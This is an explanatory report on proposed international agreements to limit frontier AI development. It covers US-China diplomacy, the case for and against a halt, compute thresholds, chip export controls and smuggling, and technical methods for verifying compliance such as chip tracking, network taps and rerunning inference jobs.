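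Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign an agreement as one. MIRI points to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

For countries that do not build frontier models, the main reason to join would be access to chips and AI services. Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising inducements are trade and a share in AI's benefits. In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can drop those more easily.

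Governments have agreed to much less than any of these drafts would require. In 2024 the United States and China declared that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026 led to an official dialogue on AI, which began in November, and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. None of these steps limits how much compute a developer may use, lets inspectors into a data centre or slows AI development.

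MIRI describes six possible stages from ordinary diplomacy to safe superintelligence. Stage one includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids and hospitals. In stage two, the United States and China would tell each other in confidence where their most important AI systems run and give notice of large training runs. The new incident channel resembles a small part of this stage. A ban on large training runs would take effect only in stage four.

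The United Nations has not gone further. The Security Council first held a session on AI in July 2023 and has discussed it again since. It can pass binding resolutions, but the United States, China and Russia are among the five countries that can veto them, so its sessions mostly show where governments stand.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They had discussed the subject for 13 years, and experts now have two years to write a text. Governments have not decided whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. These talks concern one military use of AI, so even strict rules would not restrict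 the training of frontier models.

### The case against a treaty

A halt would delay any cures that advanced AI could bring. If those cures would prevent 5% of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a 20-year halt would lead to about 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so judged by these deaths alone, the halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That threshold would be lower if future generations were counted and higher if AI's other benefits were included.

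The case for a halt therefore depends largely on how large the risk is and how much of it a halt would remove. MIRI starts from a 10% chance of extinction, and at that level a halt could be worthwhile even if it removed only part of the risk. But in a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, only 38% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. And if a halt ended in an equally dangerous race, it would not reduce the risk of extinction, however large that risk was at the start. MIRI argues that its exceptions for medicine and other applications would preserve many of AI's benefits. That argument is weaker if the largest benefits would come from the general-purpose systems that the draft agreement forbids.

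The research ban might also conflict with American free speech law, because it would cover teaching and publishing as well as laboratory work, and American courts strongly protect speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so nobody knows whether a law against publishing ideas about AI training would survive. MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that compute limits would fail without the ban.

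Opponents can also point to the poor record of treaties in general. Hoffman and colleagues concluded in a 2022 review, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except mainly in trade and finance. The United States left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. An AI agreement would have to work much better than most treaties, even though the governments involved have little trust in each other.

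Many Americans worry most that China would cheat while the United States complied. An American company that secretly broke the limits would have to worry about journalists, courts and its own staff. A Chinese project would face much less of that scrutiny, so the treaty could constrain the United States more than China. The United States would also start with poor information about how many chips China has. MIRI's own estimate of the number of H100s smuggled into China ranges from 100,000 to a million.

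MIRI replies that refusing a treaty would not stop a secret Chinese project either, while an agreement would at least put American inspectors in China's declared data centres. This argument is strong if the United States would otherwise learn less and gain nothing by racing, but weak if it would have to slow down a great deal in return for inspections that miss the most important sites. The disagreement is therefore mainly about verification and how bad losing the race would be compared with losing control of the technology.

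Some people think that one country having a lead in AI is safer than any treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable American lead would leave time for caution at the most dangerous moment, while a close race would not. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, since its leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead.

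The American lead looks too short to provide the years of extra time that Gan's model favours. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A much longer lead would also give a rival more reason to attack first. MIRI adds that the winner might be a private company in which one to ten people controlled the world's most powerful technology.

Supporters of American leadership can still accept some agreements. In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI and then negotiate from strength. The export controls he now favours give China something to bargain for, but also a reason to suspect that a treaty would make its disadvantage permanent.

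## Can limits on AI be attached to computer chips?

All five draft treaties use compute either as the thing they limit or as the trigger for closer inspection. Chips are easier to control than training data, algorithms or finished models, which anyone can copy onto a drive and send abroad in minutes. Ansari explains that outsiders can notice the electricity and buildings a large training run needs, suppliers can refuse to sell the hardware, and engineers can count the operations. Very few companies can make the chips, so a government can start tracking them at a handful of factories.

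### From lithography machine to data centre

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Each costs around $200 million or more, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship any to China.

A factory then uses these machines to make processors, usually designed by another company. Nvidia designs most AI chips but owns no factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's processors, and in 2025 it earned about 70% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking. Ansari counts only Samsung and Intel as TSMC's rivals in making the most advanced chips.

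An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it, and SK Hynix supplied more than half in 2025. In the last step, packaging, a factory joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. TSMC does much of this too. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro build the finished chips into servers for data centres.

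A shortage at any step limits the whole chip supply chain. China can probably make more AI processors than it can finish, because it lacks the memory to go with them.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google produce its own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A limit on the number of chips would therefore soon be out of date, so regulators have to measure the chips' computing power instead.

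### Turning a chip count into a rule

The amount of compute in a training run is

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers (those stored in eight binary digits). If a developer keeps 10,000 of them busy half the time for 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, the run takes 10,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ FLOP, which is California's threshold. The same chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so a rule has to specify the precision. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

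A developer can use the formula to check whether a planned run crosses a compute threshold, which would require it to report the run or ask permission. A regulator can use it to identify data centres too small to matter. At the rate above, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft. This helps explain why the draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored.

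### Which instruments exist

Ansari rates 20 chip-based mechanisms by how ready they are. In the table, "near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Instrument | What it does | Ansari's rating | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sellers need a licence to ship chips to certain countries or users | Usable now | In force in the US since 2022 |
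| Reporting by cloud providers | Companies that rent out chips report large users | Records usable now; identity checks near-term | The US ordered it in 2023 and revoked the order in 2025 |
| Licences for training | Developers report, or ask permission, above a compute threshold | Reporting usable now; enforcement by the chip needs research | The EU requires notification; permission is only proposed |
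| Chip registry | Officials record each chip's owner and location from factory to scrapyard | Near-term | Proposed |
| Location checks | A chip proves roughly where it is | Software near-term; tamper-resistant version needs research | Nvidia has built optional software |
| Compute meter in the chip | The chip counts its operations and stops at a limit | Needs research | Proposed |
| Off-switch in the chip | The chip stops unless someone renews its licence | Needs research | Proposed |
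| Limits on links between chips | Chips cannot join into large clusters | Speculative if built into the chip | Proposed |

Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. ChinaTalk argues that without identity checks on these customers, the US government cannot know how China uses compute. A customer can still split its work among several providers, each of which sees only a small job.

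Location checks rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not reply in less than about 30 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The main weakness is the secret key that identifies the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

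An off-switch would restrict a chip's use rather than only report it. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip contains 10,000 small security blocks, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When a block's allowance runs out, it disables part of the chip until a regulator sends a new digital licence. Together, the blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The difficulty is securing them against an owner who can tamper with the chip in a laboratory.

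Another design places a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip or its secrets if anyone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari is less hopeful about mechanisms built into new chips, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then four more years until enough chips have them.

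The second part of that estimate may be too long. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before a mandate would make up only 16% of the world's AI computing power two years later. But those chips would still equal all the AI computing power the world had when the mandate began, which is plenty for a government that wanted to cheat.

None of these designs has to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that even a government with the best laboratories would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and that inspectors could look for the damage. He is more worried about someone inserting a flaw at the factory, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

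### What the American controls have achieved

The best evidence on chip controls comes from the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which began in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, less than half of the smuggled compute has been exposed, much of it after the chips had arrived.

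Customs records support the conclusion that smuggling is widespread. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find that China also reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first sent. Prices are stronger evidence of smuggling, since the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

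Prosecutors have begun to catch up with chip smuggling. In October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia-powered servers to China, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies charges in the same case. Prosecutors added another defendant on 8 December, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Earlier that autumn, agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, according to the department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). The Commerce Department has also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of diverting chips, and six affiliates. Shilov (2026),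 in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, sees a gap for weaker chips.

Instead of smuggling American chips, Chinese companies could rent them in other countries' data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

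"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in five months. Linked data centres count as one, but a customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

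The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports. Lawful businesses reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and that banks froze loans for data centres there.

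A large gap remains inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. They also believe that the United States is the largest source of chips that traders send on to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

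Congress may tighten the controls further. The annual defence bill, released on 8 December, would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, make businesses track their chips, and push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would also have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the United States still allows into China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

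How well tracking works will depend on details the Commerce Department has yet to settle. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* by Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, the version of the tracking bill that a House committee passed in March lets the department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move anything incriminating first, so audits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

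The controls have probably helped keep China short of chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, as many as Broadcom shipped for Google in a single quarter of 2026. The controls have slowed Chinese models much less. Amodei estimates that they trail American models by perhaps 6 to 12 months. Better algorithms, published research and copying from American models are probably part of the reason the lag isn't longer. China can also concentrate its chips in a few companies, since no single model needs a country's entire supply.

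This record is not a fair test of a treaty, because the American controls are meant to limit a rival that wants the chips and has no duty to admit inspectors. A treaty would limit both sides and let each inspect the other's facilities. But a member that cheated could use the same smuggling routes.

### How a compute limit loses its grip

MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The table applies this estimate to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

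| Years from now | Compute needed | H100s needed for a 116-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 |
| 3 | About 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 370 |
| 6 | About 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 14 |

After three years, the developer would need about half as many chips as the American remote-access rule allows without a licence. After six years, the cluster would be too small for MIRI's inspectors to monitor.

The threefold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed by language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The rate may have risen since then because AI now does part of the research. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a developer could train the same model on 370 chips after 18 months.

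Defenders of compute limits reply that better algorithms help the largest developers too. A company with 100,000 chips will still reach a new capability before a company with 370, so a threshold that covers the largest runs gives governments some warning before a danger spreads. This is a good defence of reporting rules. It does not work for a treaty that forbids a capability outright, because nobody could train the larger model, so the capability would first appear on a small cluster. Such a treaty has to keep lowering its threshold or restrict research as well, as MIRI proposes.

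**Training over many sites.** Most controls rely on big training runs happening in one or a few large data centres. Chips in a cluster normally exchange updates constantly, but newer methods let distant groups of chips work alone for longer. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents. In one run, the sites synchronised only every 38 minutes. He also cites a calculation that a developer could have split the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, an older model, into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Each job would only just reach MIRI's draft threshold for requiring approval.

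Scher and Thiergart would respond by tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for data centres, because even a thousand hidden sites need chips from the same few suppliers. They also suggest grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links to the outside. Such a set could still run a model that answers users' questions, since text takes up little data, but it could not easily join a large training run, where chips must exchange updates to billions of parameters. Training methods that need less communication weaken this limit, but 10 billion parameters is small by frontier standards, so nobody knows how much further either the methods or the limit can be improved.

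A threshold on the compute used in a model's initial training does not cover compute spent afterward. A developer can later let the model use more compute on each answer, or change what it does with a second round of training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Limits on the chips themselves are more effective here because the same chips train and run models. A country with few chips can run only a few copies of a powerful model, however it obtained the model. But these limits also restrict ordinary uses of AI.

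**Distillation** means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which passes on much of the larger model's ability for much less compute. A company could therefore train a "teacher" above a compute threshold, never release it, and sell a "student" that falls below. A law can close this gap by covering unreleased models and counting the teacher's compute towards the student's total. It is harder to stop a foreign company from distilling a model that anyone can use online. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Companies can block suspicious customers, but those customers can open new accounts. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, so it weakens a rule meant to keep a rival behind more than it weakens a rule that stops everyone at the same level.

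**Chips made in China.** American export controls work only while China needs foreign technology. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in important steps, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography, and another that China's newest chips are close to recent Western designs. The controls may also speed up China's shift to its own technology. In a model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari also cites, very strict controls can backfire by pushing the rival to innovate, while lenient ones invite evasion.

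A treaty would suffer less from this problem because it would also cover Chinese factories. But inspectors would have to count chips at factories that no American supplier controls, and Chinese engineers would have to build any required meter or off-switch into their own designs. By an estimate that Ansari cites, the mechanisms a treaty would need most could take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. There may be more suppliers to watch by then.

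Despite these weaknesses, chips remain the easiest part of AI to control, and limits on them would be strongest in the first few years. An agreement that relied on a fixed FLOP number for decades would probably fail. The limits would only need to work for a few years if governments used that time to develop tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Who bears the cost

Most of the visible cost so far has fallen on chip companies and on countries that buy from them. Nanos and colleagues estimate that about $11 billion or more of server trade in Southeast Asia is at risk in 2026. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre there now needs its supplier to get an American licence, while an American company doing the same only has to file reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the United States may penalise countries that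 tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their imports. The rule may help keep chips from China, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

Countries with few or no AI chips have the least say. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, distinguish a "Compute South", which is poorly placed to shape how AI develops, from a "Compute Desert", which has no real way to influence it through chips. Remote off-switches would make these countries more dependent on others. A government that ran its hospitals on foreign chips would have to trust that nobody would switch them off in a trade dispute. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would lower that risk, but nobody has built such a system, and Ansari rates such shared control as speculative.

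These countries would also suffer from an AI catastrophe that they did nothing to cause, so they have reasons to want limits on the largest developers. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would hardly affect them. The burden on them would grow as better algorithms forced the threshold down, until the limit applied to universities, hospitals and small companies that had never taken part in the AI race.

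## Could the parties detect a violation?

Investigators have probably exposed less than half of the computing power that smugglers took into China. A treaty would need much better detection, but its inspectors would have more help, because each side would have declared its data centres.

The parties would have to check different things for different rules. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that a government or company might need to prove, including claims about how it trained a model, how the model did on safety tests, what people use the model for, and how much compute it runs on.

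Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping newly made chips from leaving the system, finding existing chips outside it, and making sure that monitored sites follow the rules. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible.

### Keeping track of new chips

In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and any factory whose output they cannot track stops production. As a last resort, the parties could halt all production of AI chips.

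A lower compute limit makes each missing server more serious, although it does not make the chips harder to count. If a violation takes 10,000 chips, a few missing servers hardly matter, but if it takes 320, forty missing servers with eight chips each are enough.

Nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. That may change if weaker chips become good enough for a violation. Even then, the factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

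This assessment covers only what is technically possible. Much else can go wrong in practice, as the smuggling of chips despite American export controls shows. The smuggled chips came from the same few factories that the parties to a treaty would monitor. But no public register tracked each chip after its sale, as one would under a treaty, so the smuggling is better evidence against relying on sellers' paperwork than against tracking.

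### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. More work could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. A treaty's inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and the data centres that Epoch identified contain only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. They should be able to locate more than Epoch did, since Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites.

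Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the power needed to run 10,000 H100s. Their cooling equipment looks out of place on such small buildings, while data centres that draw less power use the same cooling equipment as hotels and hospitals. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that drew less.

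Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts each.

The compute formula shows how much computation a site near the detection limit could do. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. In 90 days, one chip would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 10,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵. The table applies the same rate to the limits in the draft treaties.

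| Training limit | Draft with this limit | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Power | Would satellites find an ordinary site of this size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | 3 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI | 320 | 0.3 MW | Very unlikely |

The strictest limit is therefore the hardest to police. But a project just over MIRI's limit would use less compute than some existing models took to train, so failing to detect it would not be a disaster today. The more important question is whether a secret project could become dangerous before anyone found it. MIRI's low limit is meant to leave a margin for better algorithms, and that margin shrinks with each year of algorithmic progress.

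The 10-megawatt figure applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At the rate above, 100,000 chips could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which exceeds the limits proposed by MIRI and by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The evidence for these sizes is thin. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

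The search for hidden chips would be easier if the parties could track new ones, because a hidden stock could no longer grow and inspectors would have to find it only once. They would have to do so soon after the agreement began, because better algorithms would let the chips they missed do more every year.

### Checking declared work without seeing it

Most chips would presumably be in data centres that the parties had declared. The easiest thing to check there is that the machines are off, because inspectors know where the chips are and can watch someone cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think this can be done even if all the more sophisticated methods fail.

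David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a pause on training agreed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it. He says he is not an expert, but his conclusion agrees with the specialists' accounts. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on for permitted work. Without them, a treaty is much more expensive, though not impossible.

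A running data centre is hard to inspect because its owner has good reasons to keep inspectors from seeing its models and customer data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six kinds of evidence that could show what the chips are doing while keeping most of this information confidential.

| Source of evidence | How it would work | Main weakness |
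|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Both sides must trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record data for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' total activity with the declared work | Predicting the right reading is an unsolved problem |
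| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Power measurement is mainly useful for finding undeclared work. If a company's declared jobs should use 60% of a cluster's capacity but the meters suggest 90%, the company has to explain the other 30%.

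Baker and colleagues think that each of these sources, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The three that depend on people need little preparation, but parties could probably get around the three technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems.

Combining sources helps a great deal if they fail independently. Three such sources that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. But a government that controls both the building and the people in it might weaken several sources at once, and together they would then catch fewer violations.

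### One check from declaration to result

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, contains the most detailed design for such a check. The design is meant for existing data centres and for rival governments that trust neither each other nor each other's hardware. Engineers should be able to install it within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware.

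Suppose a Chinese company declares that it uses a group of servers only to run an approved model for customers, and American inspectors want to check. A customer asks the model to summarise a contract.

1. The request and the answer pass through a network tap on the cable that connects the servers to the outside. The tap converts the traffic into *hashes*, short codes that would come out differently if anyone changed the data, but that do not reveal it.
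2. The hashes leave on a cable that splits in two, so that the inspectors and the company receive the same thing. The company calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The company keeps the original data and writes a list of what each stretch of traffic contained. In this case, the entry would describe an answer from the approved model to a particular request.
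4. Later, perhaps months later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The company has to bring the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
5. Some of these computers belong to the Americans and some to the Chinese. Each side's machines check the data against the hashes and the company's list, then run the model again on the same request to see whether it gives the same answer.
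6. Each side's machines also check that the model is on the approved list and that the customer was not using it for something forbidden.
7. If the two sides' machines agree that all is well, the inspectors learn only that the sample passed. The contract never leaves the building.

The check fails outright if the company can't produce the data or the data don't match the hashes. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the company may have made a false declaration, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' machines get different results, nothing leaves the isolated computers and an investigation begins.

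Using one set of computers that both sides trusted would be simpler, but Cankaya thinks nobody knows how to build it. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to make electronics that rival nuclear powers would both accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Under the design, both sides therefore need to trust only parts such as glass fibre splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

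Random sampling keeps the amount of repeated work small. If inspectors re-run one job in a thousand and a company has falsely declared 5,000 jobs, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the company has falsely declared only 100, the chance of missing them all is about 90%. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large secret training run than a few forbidden requests.

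Rerunning a job can reveal a violation only if the job gives the same answer twice when nobody has cheated. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, and small differences in rounding can change a model's answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that software can predict this rounding and reproduce it exactly, which removes one of the main technical objections to rerunning jobs as a check.

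*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead proposes testing how well a permitted computation predicts the data that left the servers. The better the prediction, the less room there is in the data for the results of undeclared work. The paper also describes zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for the isolated computers. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a program produced a certain output, without revealing the program's confidential data.

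Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to tapping traffic that enters and leaves a site. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on these connections add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of a data centre. Traffic between machines inside the building is far heavier and therefore harder to tap.

Deciding what a failed check means could be harder than running the check. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day, so if one check in a million failed when there was no violation, there would be several false alarms a day. Treating every alarm as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement. But if the parties get used to blaming faulty equipment, a cheater can use the same excuse. The parties would need to agree in advance how much more a company must disclose after each kind of failure, and run trials to learn how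 often checks fail when nobody is cheating.

### How far the pilots have got

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assessed which agreements governments could verify if they began immediately, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It found that governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after the five years. The report rated an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies as a "maybe", even after five years.

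Harack and colleagues based these answers on pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers could train large models across many small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty would have to cover secret military uses. Their forecast is more doubtful in assuming five years of serious effort, which has hardly begun.

*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, published by Tom Milton in August 2026, estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide worked full-time on verification and that the field had spent less than £15 million in total. Milton runs Amodo, a British company that develops verification equipment, so he benefits if governments think the field is short of money. Even if his estimates are several times too low, the effort is tiny for something that rival powers would have to trust with their security.

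Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its most concrete result so far is on a supporting technique, wiping a machine's memory and proving that it was wiped. A wipe gives inspectors some assurance that no results of undeclared work remain in the machine. The operator fills the memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the inspectors choose. The inspectors then request the numbers at random locations and allow too little time to recalculate them, so only a machine that stored the numbers can return them in time.

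Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports that the method worked on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes. Amodo estimated from speed tests on H200 hardware that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks. Including the disks would raise this to more than 24 hours, because the drive that Amodo tested slowed down sharply after writing about 12 gigabytes. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of a tray's working time without the disks and all of it with them. Both figures are extrapolations, and Amodo had to correct its first version, which had left out part of a security requirement.

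Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing a different set of tools on two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The pilot covers claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they are running. The institute's security experts plan their attacks on the system without telling Lucid, and the results will come out whether or not the system withstands them. This independence is the most useful feature of the project, because a company that tests its own product may not look hard for its failures.

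When Lucid described the project in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, it had no results yet and expected the work to take 18 months. It aims, among other things, to estimate compute from power readings with an error of at most 10%. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 10% error could equal the output of 10,000 chips, which over 90 days is about 30 times MIRI's training limit. Even if the pilot succeeds, power readings would therefore need to be supplemented with other evidence.

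Lucid Computing writes that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. According to an Amodo status report that Lucid cites, the underlying algorithms have made good progress, but the security of the re-running computers, the installation of taps and the physical protection of sites are behind schedule.

Chinese and Western scholars have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let China and the United States cooperate on more of the risks they share.

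### Ideas, AI researchers and forbidden uses

All these methods work best for detecting large amounts of computation. A better training algorithm may start as a few pages of mathematics and some experiments too small to come near a compute limit or show up on a power meter. This makes the research ban in MIRI's draft much harder to check than its limit on training. Inspectors would depend mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and would find little evidence if a researcher had only thought of an idea.

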